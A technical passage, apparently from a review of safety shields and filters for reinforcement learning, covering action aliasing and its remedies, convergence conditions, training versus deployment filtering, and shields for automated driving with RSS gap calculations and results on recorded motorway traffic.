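$$\nabla_u\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one instead of two. It preserves changes along the edge and removes changes perpendicular to it. If the critic's slope is $(-1,-1)$, meaning that decreasing either component would be better, the actor receives the gradient $(-0.16,\,0.12)$. The update moves the proposal along the edge and even increases the second component. At a corner, the matrix is zero and the actor receives no gradient.

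The same happens to the example car 27.2 metres from the obstacle, where projection caps its acceleration at 0.78 m/s². If the best acceleration were −1 m/s² and the actor proposed 2 m/s², the actor would get a zero gradient from an exact critic if the projection were part of the environment, and a zero gradient through the projection if it were part of the policy.

Markgraf and colleagues expect the flat critic to do less harm in practice, because a learned critic is never exact. The network may smooth over the edge of the safe region and leave a slight slope towards it. But the software calculates the Jacobian exactly, so the part of the gradient that the Jacobian removes is always lost.

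How well each design works also depends on whether the best action lies inside the safe set or on its boundary. In the quadrotor example, it was inside, and neither design reached it. In a navigation example, it was on the boundary. With the shield in the environment, the policy learned to propose an unsafe action that the shield projected onto the best safe one, so aliasing did no harm. When the shield was in the policy instead, the policy got stuck at a corner.

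### Remedies and their results

The usual remedy with the shield in the environment is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction:

$$r'=r-w\,\|u-\Phi(x,u)\|^2.$$

Penalizing the squared correction gives the critic a slope back towards the safe set in the direction that projection had flattened. A constant penalty separates unsafe proposals from safe ones but leaves the slope among the unsafe ones at zero. For the car, proposals of 1 and 2 would receive the same constant penalty, whereas their squared corrections are 0.05 and 1.49.

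When the shield is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot fix the projection's Jacobian, so the training signal has to bypass the projection. One option is to add the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This term covers only the current step, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the boundary of the safe set, so it can move proposals to the boundary but not into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, an extra network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties from the proposal. Because this estimate includes later corrections, it can also move the policy into the interior.

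They compared these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a planar quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained seven agents per setting. The table gives TD3's average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the result for the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2, which somewhat overstates how well the remedies work.

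| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the shield in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks. The penalty critic worked better where safe actions are also good for the task, while the added loss worked better in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in navigation.

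However, training with the shield in the policy took 3.6 times as much computing time in navigation, about 6 times as much for the pendulum and about 12 times as much for the other two tasks. Putting the shield in the environment is therefore a sensible default, and moving it into the policy is worth trying only with a deterministic algorithm and enough time for the longer training.

The penalty weight needs careful tuning in either design. Without a penalty, an A2C agent on the pendulum needed 170 corrections per episode and scored −177. A weight of 0.5 cut corrections to 0.5 per episode and raised the score to −25, but with a weight of 2 the score was only −156. TD3 on the same task needed only about one correction per hundred episodes, so a penalty had few corrections to prevent, yet a weight of 2 lowered its score from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation, raising A2C's weight from zero to 1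 increased corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2.

### When convergence guarantees survive

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), given enough exploration and suitable step sizes. Alshiekh and colleagues worked out when this guarantee still holds with a shield. They combine the states of the environment and the shield into one state and treat the shield's corrections as part of the transitions between these combined states. The result, called a product MDP, is itself an ordinary MDP, so the same algorithms converge on it.

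The argument holds under two conditions. First, the agent must observe the shield's state, such as the counter that blocks the water tank's valve, unless the current observation already determines that state. Second, the shield must choose substitute actions by a fixed rule. The choice may be random, but its probabilities must not change over time.

Several shields described earlier break these conditions. A shield that extends its list of allowed actions between episodes changes the rules while the agent is learning, and so does a safety critic that keeps training. A predictive filter that falls back on a stored plan has a memory that the agent usually cannot see. Agents may still learn well with such shields, but the proof does not cover these cases. The proof also transfers a guarantee only if the learning algorithm already has one, and most deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not.

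An agent could converge to a poor policy if the shield blocked the good ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The filter and the environment must not change over time, rewards must be bounded, and every episode must start in the safe set. Under these conditions, if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives performance within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never violates the constraint. This holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best one is still available in the filtered environment.

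Most real shields are more cautious than this and have a smaller safe set, so the same reasoning guarantees only the best policy that the shield allows. The theorem is also consistent with the aliasing problem, because it describes what an algorithm achieves if it gets close to the optimum, and aliasing can prevent a gradient method from getting there.

Oh and colleagues trained agents with safety filters on two wheeled-robot tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard simulated benchmark, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy and checked that the robot could reach a stop. It allowed no violations, and its agents received at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. A filter that relied on a learned safety value alone allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered baseline. Filtering sped up learning when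 the robot circled at high speed near a wall, but made little difference when it drove to a goal past a few pillars.

### Why the shield must stay on

An agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If the car's agent receives the ordinary reward after a correction, it earns as much by proposing 2 m/s² at 27.2 metres as by proposing 0.78. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can therefore include unsafe proposals. Punishing these proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that the final policy makes none. The paper concludes that the shield has to remain active after training, whether or not unsafe proposals are punished.

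In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO agents with and without a predictive safety filter, then tested each agent with and without the filter. The task was to fly a simulated quadrotor in a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly beyond the quadrotor's position limits, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraint. The highest possible return was 250.

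| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With small weights, the agents could barely fly without the filter. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return. However, every type of agent violated the constraints without the filter, so an unchanged return is not evidence that a policy is safe on its own.

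*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025), by contrast, describes a way to train a policy to run without a safety filter. During training, a control barrier function filters the agent's actions, and the reward favors safer ones, so that the policy learns the constraint. A real humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This is useful for a robot whose computer is too slow to run a filter. However, the evidence that the finished policy is safe without the filter comes from experiments rather than a proof.

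A suitable reward does not replace the shield during training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that also choose how long to wait before their next command. Policies that had only a reward for stability needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many commands per episode as policies trained and run with a shield.

### Filtering during training or only at deployment

An engineer could train an agent without a shield in simulation and add one before deployment. This is simpler and makes each training step faster, but the deployed system then behaves differently from the one the agent learned on. The agent may keep choosing actions that would violate a limit while the shield keeps correcting them, which produces a rapid oscillation called chattering.

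In the 2024 quadrotor tests, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues filtered every action during training, penalised the squared correction, and started episodes only from states in which the filter could find a valid plan. Together these changes raised the filtered return from 200 to 214 and roughly halved the measure of jerky commands. The gain over the best unfiltered agent was only about 4 points, well within the variation between runs. During training, however, the share of steps that violated a constraint fell from 83 to 0.22 per cent. It did not reach zero because the team had softened the filter's constraints so that its optimisation always had a solution.

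The changes also made each training step take five times as long, at 11.6 instead of 2.3 milliseconds. Agents trained with filtering and safe starts needed only 40 per cent as many steps to reach a return of 200, but still took about twice as long to get there. In a more detailed simulation, where each step was already slow, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time. On a real quadrotor, with five flights per method, filtered training raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375. An agent trained with only a penalty for violations reached 312 and flew more smoothly.

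These results suggest that training with a well-chosen penalty can prepare an agent for a filter almost as well as training with the filter itself, at least for tracking a fixed path. The difference was much larger in a harder task. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each robot tries to reach a line behind its opponent. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against a simulated adversary, then trained the playing policy with that filter in the environment. The policy received no information about the filter and no penalty for corrections.

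They compared it with four policies trained by conventional methods, such as penalties and cost limits, and with the same four after adding the filter at deployment. In the table, each robot has the same task.

| Training method | Wins | Wins with filter added | Games without a violation | Same, with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the filter | n/a | 76.5% | n/a | 90.0% |
| Ending the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
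| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made the conventional policies about as safe as the one trained with it, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that these policies had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions in some states and the repeated corrections made them play worse. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, in one case from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent.

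The policy trained inside the filter also did best in trials against a person, winning 7 of 10 rounds in each role. The best conventional policy won 5 in one role and 6 in the other. With only ten rounds per role, these differences are weak evidence. The conventional policies also played without the filter, so only the simulations isolate the effect of training with it. The filter was imperfect, since one simulated game in ten still contained a violation. The accompanying theorem assumes perfect filters and opponents who also play safely.

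### Reducing interventions

A correction can be safe and still unpleasant, such as an emergency stop next to a person. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found it hard to tune a fixed penalty to discourage such interventions. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while 0.1 made the agent avoid the shield above all else and ruined its performance.

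The ordinary shield checks one control step at a time and always keeps a verified stop in reserve. Each of the agent's actions lasts several control steps, so an action can pass at first and trigger the stop halfway through. Proactive methods instead check the whole action, followed by a stop, before it begins. If this check fails, *proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes, and *proactive projection* shortens the planned movement to the longest stretch that avoids all obstacles. A failed search makes the motion less comfortable, but the ordinary shield is still running and keeps it safe.

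In a simulated task where a six-joint arm reached for targets near a moving person, emergency interventions occurred in 2.5 per cent of steps, or about ten per 400-step episode. Replacement and projection both reduced this to about 0.25 per cent. Performance dropped slightly with projection but not with replacement. An agent trained to keep interventions below a set limit never learned the arm task properly. In navigation tasks, replacement helped much less because random sampling often failed to find a verified action.

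These figures cover only emergency stops. The proactive methods also change the agent's action, so the total intervention rate may have fallen by less. They replace abrupt corrections with earlier, gentler ones. It is also unclear whether the agent itself learns to propose better actions, which is the goal of the squared penalty and of training inside the filter.

### A training checklist

1. Fix the shield before training starts. If its bounds or its safety critic change later, treat the agent as untrained for the new shield and test it again.
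2. Give the agent everything the shield remembers.
3. Start episodes only in states that the shield classes as recoverable.
4. Begin with the shield in the environment and an unmodified algorithm. Log the proposal, the executed action and the task reward separately from any penalty.
5. Scale the components of the action to comparable ranges, then try several weights for a squared-correction penalty, including zero. Choose by task reward with the shield on.
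6. If a deterministic policy still stalls, try the shield in the policy with an added loss or a penalty critic.
7. Deploy the policy with the shield it trained with. Test it once in simulation with the shield off, to learn how much it depends on the shield.

The intervention rate is the most useful number to watch, but it has to be read together with the return.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
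|---|---|---|
| The intervention rate does not fall and the return stalls | Action aliasing | Add or raise the squared penalty |
| The intervention rate stays high but the return keeps rising | The best safe actions lie on the boundary | Whether the corrections are small and smooth enough to accept |
| The intervention rate falls to zero and so does task performance | The penalty is too strong | Lower the weight |
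| The intervention rate rises with the penalty | Safety and task pull in different directions | Remove the penalty or use an added policy loss |
| The shield acts on most steps | The shield is controlling the system and the agent contributes little | Whether the agent does better than the fallback alone |
| Commands alternate rapidly near a limit | Chattering | Train with the filter on, or make it intervene earlier |
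| The robot stops short of its goal or circles while the shield is active | The filter has created a false resting point or a cycle | Retune the policy and the filter together |
| Any violation occurs under a hard shield | A softened constraint, a bad starting state or a wrong model | Stop training until the cause is known |

In *Learning When to Act*, the shield acted on 80.6 per cent of a pendulum agent's steps when the waiting time was fixed, and the system behaved like a conventional linear controller. A system can also stop short of its goal, at a false resting point, even when the original controller is stable and the filter is correct. For example, if an obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its goal, projection may cancel the forward motion and leave nothing to steer the robot sideways. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres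 and colleagues, 2026) removed such resting points in simulations of linear systems by optimising the controller and the filter together, while the system stayed inside the safe set.

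## Shielding a driving agent

Driving is harder to shield than balancing a pendulum, because a car's safety depends on what other drivers do next. Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (about 2023) describes an unusually complete design for motorways. The shield predicts every lawful movement of the surrounding vehicles, adjusts the agent's plan to avoid them all, and keeps the adjusted plan as a fallback for the next cycle.

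### What the agent decides

A driving agent can choose a manoeuvre, a trajectory, or the steering and acceleration for a single step. If it chooses among manoeuvres, such as changing to the left lane, the shield can check every option and mask the unsafe ones. A separate planner must then turn the manoeuvre into a path, so the agent is limited to the paths that planner can produce. Controlling steering and acceleration directly gives the agent the most freedom, but one short step doesn't show whether the car can still stop afterwards, so the shield has to work out the rest of the plan itself.

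Wang and Althoff's agent proposes a trajectory for the next two seconds, divided into 50 steps. Each step has two numbers, one for motion along the lane and one for motion across it. To keep the ride smooth, these numbers control how the acceleration and the curvature of the path change. This is a lot to learn by trial and error, and without a shield the agent almost always crashed or left the road during the first third of its training.

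### One planning cycle

The car makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds:

1. The sensors and tracking software supply the car's own state and a list of the surrounding vehicles. The shield allows for errors of 0.1 metres in the car's position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed.
2. The agent proposes a two-second plan.
3. The shield predicts every place that each other vehicle could lawfully occupy in each time interval.
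4. It computes the safe final states, in which the car has enough room to avoid a collision after the plan ends.
5. It computes where the car could go, removes the places that other vehicles could occupy, and looks for corridors that lead to a safe final state.
6. It finds the plan closest to the agent's that stays in a corridor and ends in a safe final state. It solves one quadratic program for the motion along the lane and another for the motion across it.
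7. The car's low-level controllers turn the first 0.4 seconds of the plan into pedal and steering commands, and the shield stores the rest.

If step 6 finds no plan, the car continues with the stored one. Like a predictive safety filter, this fallback ensures that the car always has a verified plan, provided that the other drivers behave as predicted.

The plan can end with the vehicle still moving, as long as there is enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead. Stopping completely from 30 metres per second takes 2.6 seconds even at 11.5 m/s², the strongest braking in this model. The set of safe final states is not always convex, so the shield uses a convex subset that covers, on average, 92 per cent of the full set's area.

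The whole check took 473 milliseconds on average on a server, including 185 for prediction and about 112 each for finding corridors and solving the two quadratic programs. This version is too slow because the car needs a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect it to run faster without its Python interfaces.

A shield must also account for the distance the car covers while the computer is working. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* describes the usual method, which is to reserve a fixed computing time, predict where the car could be when that time ends, and start the check from there. With 0.4 seconds reserved, a car at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres before the new plan takes effect.

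### Predicting every lawful motion

Many planners predict the most likely path of each vehicle, which gives no guarantee, because a driver may do something unlikely. Set-based prediction computes the whole region that a vehicle could occupy. Wang and Althoff combine three limits on that region:

- *Physics.* The vehicle can accelerate by at most 11.5 m/s² in any direction.
- *Lane rules.* It does not reverse, stays in the lanes open to it, and respects the speed limit with a tolerance of 20 per cent.
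- *Safe distance.* Certain vehicles must not move too close to the shielded car, so the shield removes the places where they would break this rule.

A shield that predicts other vehicles' movements from physical limits alone leaves the car too little room to drive. A vehicle can deviate from its expected position by up to $\tfrac12\cdot 11.5\,t^2$, which is 0.9 metres after 0.4 seconds, 3.7 metres after 0.8 seconds and 23 metres after two seconds. A vehicle in the next lane could therefore be in front of the car in less than a second. Assuming that drivers obey traffic rules removes most of these possibilities, but the guarantee then depends on drivers obeying them. When the shield detects a violation, it widens the limit or drops the rule for as long as the violation lasts.

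A simpler prediction assumes only that every vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can in its own lane. In one of Wang and Althoff's examples, this works for 0.4 seconds, but after one second it misses a vehicle that has changed lanes. Wang and Althoff also tested a barrier-function shield that relies on this prediction, using random actions and planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The car caused collisions or left the road more often as the horizon grew. With set-based prediction, it did neither at any horizon tested. The barrier method was originally meant for single steps, so the result is mainly evidence against using the simple prediction over longer horizons.

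### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, includes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle. In the worst case, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum $b_{\max}$. The car behind may keep accelerating at up to $a_{\max}$ for a response time $\rho$ before it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. If $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car, the gap must be at least

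$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | Travel at the original speed during the response time | 10.0 m |
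| $\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2$ | Extra travel if the car is still accelerating | 0.25 m |
| $(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2/2b_{\min}$ | Braking distance from the resulting 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| $-v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ | Distance the front car covers before it stops | −25.0 m |
| $d_{\min}$ | Required gap | 40.4 m |

The required gap corresponds to about two seconds of travel. It depends strongly on the assumptions:

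| Change from the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| The response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate during the response time | 35.0 m |
| The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 12.8 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The response time has to cover everything between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes take hold, including the shield's own computing time.

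Wang and Althoff use a similar formula without the acceleration terms, which is valid only if the rear car does not speed up during the delay. They assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at up to 11.5 m/s² for both vehicles, so their shield allows a gap of only 6 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s. If the rear car could brake at only 8 m/s², it would need 13.6 metres. Two shields that both guarantee a safe distance can therefore allow very different gaps, so a comparison should start with their assumed braking and delay values.

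### When another driver cuts in

Suppose another car moves in 25 metres ahead, also at 20 metres per second. The required RSS gap is 40.4 metres, so the situation is now unsafe, though the shielded car did nothing wrong. If the new car holds its speed, the shielded car can restore a safe gap by responding after 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s² for about 0.7 seconds. By then it has slowed to 17.3 metres per second, which reduces the required gap to 25.9 metres, and the actual gap has grown to the same distance.

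If the new car immediately brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops 50 metres ahead of where the shielded car was when it cut in. The shielded car travels 10 metres before it responds, so it must then brake at 5 m/s² or harder to avoid a collision. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² can do this, but it could not avoid a collision if the new car had cut in less than 10 metres ahead.

The shield's prediction excludes unlawful cut-ins, so no earlier plan allows for one. After such a cut-in, step 6 may find no solution. In Wang and Althoff's tests, the car then follows its stored plan to the end. If the shield still has no solution, an emergency planner brakes fully when the gap ahead is too short and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the vehicle behind. They chose this simple planner to make the tests easy to reproduce. A real car would be safer if it immediately rechecked the stored plan against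 the new prediction, because the cut-in broke an assumption behind that plan.

A shield can also respond in ways other than braking. In the experiments in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), a human-driven car swerved into the path of an automated car during a lane swap. A controller that made the smallest safe change to the automated car's original plan avoided the other car fairly smoothly and still completed the swap, while one that switched to the best escape manoeuvre swerved violently off the road. The paper concedes that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

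### Tests on recorded motorway traffic

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested a shield that blocks unsafe manoeuvres in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). The agent could change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, or stay in its lane. For each option, the shield generated possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds, each followed by full braking, and compared them with the predicted positions of the other vehicles. It masked an option if none of its paths was safe. If every option was masked, a verified cruise controller took over and kept the car in its lane.

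The test used highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The team removed one vehicle from each recording and had the agent drive from that vehicle's first position to its last. They trained agents with two kinds of neural network, including an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier observations.

| Agent | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, no shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
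| Without memory, no shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory, shielded | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory, shielded | 0% | 75.4% |

The shield prevented every collision the agent would have been responsible for, but the agent reached its goal less often. When the shield was switched off after training, the agents trained with it collided in 23 and 27 per cent of the test scenarios. Agents trained without a shield and tested with one reached the goal without a collision in 87 per cent of scenarios, as often as the best agent trained with it.

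For this task, then, training with the shield brought no lasting benefit if done in simulation. It was also slower. Each training step took 49 times as long with the shield, and although the shielded agents needed only a third as many steps, training took about 16 times as long overall.

Wang and Althoff's later test used 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each, taken from the same recordings. They first ran the shield with random actions to see which scenarios it could handle. They removed the 16.5 per cent in which it found no safe plan along the lane even at the start, leaving 2,352. In these, their agent never caused a collision or left the road during training, and it learned much faster than an agent without a shield.

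That result excludes the scenarios that were hardest for the shield, although human drivers had been in the same positions when the drone filmed them. Some of those drivers may have been too close to the vehicle ahead. In other cases, the shield's approximations may have ruled out a safe plan.

Recorded traffic is also limited because the other vehicles cannot react to the agent. If the agent slows down, a recorded vehicle may drive into it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues excluded such collisions. In Wang and Althoff's run with random actions, 11.5 per cent of scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. A real driver would have braked in many of these scenarios, but might also have done something that no vehicle in the recordings did.

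### Shields for trajectories, steering and acceleration

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) aims to prevent collisions while a robot is still learning. Its agent chooses a few numbers that define a short trajectory, and the shield uses a simplified motion model to compute where each possible choice could lead. If the chosen trajectory could hit something, the shield randomly samples other choices to find a safe one. One benchmark is a simulated drone flying through a 100-metre tunnel of randomly placed boxes.

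*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, from 2022, replaced random sampling with an optimisation that finds the smallest correction. On the tunnel benchmark, both shields changed the agent's action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, but the optimisation made the average correction about 7 per cent smaller. The paper's driving test used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. The test included moving vehicles, whose positions the shield predicted with the set-based method.

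With the shield, the number of scenarios in which the agent collided fell from 10 to zero, and the number in which it reached the goal rose from 1,907 to 1,925. The optimisation took 43 milliseconds on average, a small part of the 400 milliseconds between plans. That time excludes predicting the other vehicles and computing the car's own reachable sets, which were computed before the test.

This result looks better than the lane-changing result because the shield did not reduce the agent's performance, but the safety guarantee was weaker. The shield checked only the next 0.8 seconds and did not require the plan to end in a safe state, so the car could pass every check and still reach a state from which it could not recover. The car had no collisions in 2,000 scenarios, which suggests that this is rare but is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15 per cent.

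The same paper tested the shield on a real F1TENTH car, a model racing car about half a metre long. The team fitted a conformant model to recordings of the car and trained the agent without a shield on similar simulated courses. On the real course, the unshielded car crashed into an obstacle, while the shielded car drove round it and reached the goal. The projection took 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer. In that time, the car moves 7 centimetres at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, while a car at 20 metres per second would move 2.8 metres. The experiment shows that the method can run on a vehicle with real sensor noise, but the test was mild because the car was slow and the obstacle was stationary.

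For car following, the agent controls only the acceleration, so a barrier function is a natural choice. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) simulated five cars in a line, with an agent driving the fourth. The agent had to save fuel in congested traffic while a barrier function kept it at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The shield had only a rough model of the agent's car and an inaccurate model of the drivers around it, so it learned the model error from data and added a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

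The agent committed no violations with the shield, while almost all trials without it included collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy, but the shield still kept it safe. To help the agent learn, the method adds an estimate of the shield's earlier corrections to the agent's next proposals, so that learning continues from the actions the car actually took. The paper assumes that a valid safe set is already available, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

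| Test | Setting | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changing, 2020 | Simulated car in recorded motorway traffic | Moving, but cannot react |
| Two-second plans, about 2023 | Simulated car in recorded motorway traffic | Moving, but cannot react |
| Action projection, 2022 | CommonRoad simulation | Moving |
| Action projection, 2022 | Real model car | Stationary obstacle |
| Car following, 2019 | Simulated line of five cars | Moving |

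None of these studies describes a shield around a learned planner in a production car or a test of one on public roads. Wang and Althoff's work comes closest, because engineers have used their simplified vehicle model in real test drives, but their agent and its shield ran only in simulation.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work covers some of what the earlier tests left out, including delayed observations and more realistic simulators. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes itself as the first to use shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. It develops a shield that keeps the agent safe when observations arrive late and tests it in a grid world and in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It also reports on using probabilistic shields for automated valet parking.

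If the measurements are 0.2 seconds old, the vehicle ahead may already have been braking for that long. In the RSS formula, this delay raises the response time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and the required gap from 40.4 to 46.7 metres. A shield that ignored the delay would approve gaps more than 6 metres too short.

Ascari and colleagues (2026) tested their shield for multi-step actions on the map with unreliable braking and on a larger simulated city map. On the larger map, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, and the agent also had to avoid a military zone. The safe route was a long detour, so an agent that looked only one step ahead could easily head the wrong way. With a safety estimate trained in advance, the shielded agent had almost no violations. When it learned the estimate during the task, it still had 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent with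 the same multi-step actions and 83 per cent fewer than an agent trained with a cost limit. The map is a grid, so these results are more about choosing a route than controlling a vehicle.

Other researchers study connected vehicles, which share information by radio. A shield can then use another vehicle's actual plan instead of allowing for everything the vehicle might do. The braking-based barrier of Xu and colleagues does this. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) also applies barrier functions to connected vehicles, but uses them to inform the learning itself. Shared plans would solve much of the prediction problem, but only if all the vehicles involved take part and the messages are reliable.

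### Hidden road users

A parked van may hide a pedestrian from the car's sensors, and a shield that considers only detected road users cannot react to that pedestrian. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends set-based prediction to road users who might be hidden. A shield using this method assumes that someone could be in a hidden area and predicts where that person could go.

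Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop in time only at 10.4 m/s (about 37 km/h) or less. At 5 metres from the van, the limit falls to 5.8 m/s (about 21 km/h). A car that allowed for this at every parked vehicle would crawl through most city streets. Driving at a normal speed requires assuming that pedestrians do not step straight into traffic, which is often true of adults but a poor assumption near a school.

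A shield should also allow for a stationary vehicle just beyond the sensor range. The agent in the 2020 lane-changing study could detect vehicles up to 150 metres away. With that range, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² must not exceed about 118 kilometres per hour if it is to stop in time.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tries to make this caution less restrictive. Its planner may follow a "hopeful" plan, which assumes things go well, but only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step for every movement the other road users could make. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback from the previous step. In the van example, the car can keep moving towards the van as long as it can still stop if someone appears. The guarantee holds only if the car starts with a safe plan and the predicted sets contain every real movement. These sets also rely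 on traffic rules, so an unlawful movement can still break the guarantee.

### Dense traffic

In dense traffic, the predicted regions of the other vehicles can fill almost all the space. Krasowski and colleagues found that their agent drove more cautiously than normal drivers in such situations. This is because the shield requires larger gaps than dense traffic leaves. Suppose the car wants to move between two cars in the next lane, and all three are travelling at 20 metres per second. It needs a safe gap in front and behind, which with the RSS values from the example takes $40.4+40.4+4.5=85.3$ metres, including the car's own length. If the cars in that lane follow each other at two-second intervals, the space between them is only about 35.5 metres, so the shield would never allow the lane change.

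With Wang and Althoff's values, the same lane change needs only 16.5 metres, so it would be possible. But those values assume that the drivers behind can respond in 0.3 seconds and brake as hard as the best cars allow on a dry road, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary driver.

Human drivers solve the problem by negotiating. They signal, move slightly towards the gap and wait for someone to slow down. A set-based shield does not rely on another driver's likely cooperation, because that driver may still refuse. The agent can signal, adjust its speed beside a gap and wait, but the shield approves the lane change only once the other driver has made room. Testing this requires simulated drivers who react to the agent, because vehicles in recorded traffic do not.

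### Rules beyond avoiding collisions

Traffic rules affect a shield in two ways. A rule that others must follow makes their predicted regions smaller and gives the car more room. A rule that the car must follow removes some of its own actions. Engineers often write both kinds in temporal logic, and Krasowski (2024) uses such rules as safety specifications in a dissertation on autonomous vehicles. For example, a rule on following distance could be written as

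$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{vehicle ahead}\,\wedge\,\neg\,\text{cut-in during the last 3 s}\ \Rightarrow\ d\ge d_{\min}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every time". The exception is necessary because a car cannot be expected to have a safe gap at the moment someone cuts in. In the earlier example, the car restored the gap in about 1.2 seconds, well within the limit. To enforce the rule, the shield needs a timer in its state, like the counter for the water tank's valve. It also needs a second rule that makes the car start opening the gap at once, or the agent could wait for almost three seconds and then find that braking no longer helps.

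Rules about intersections are harder because braking is not always safe there. A car that stops halfway across may block a vehicle that cannot stop in time. Wang and Althoff's review of earlier shields lists one for intersections that uses RSS but has no valid guarantee, because it assumes braking is always safe.

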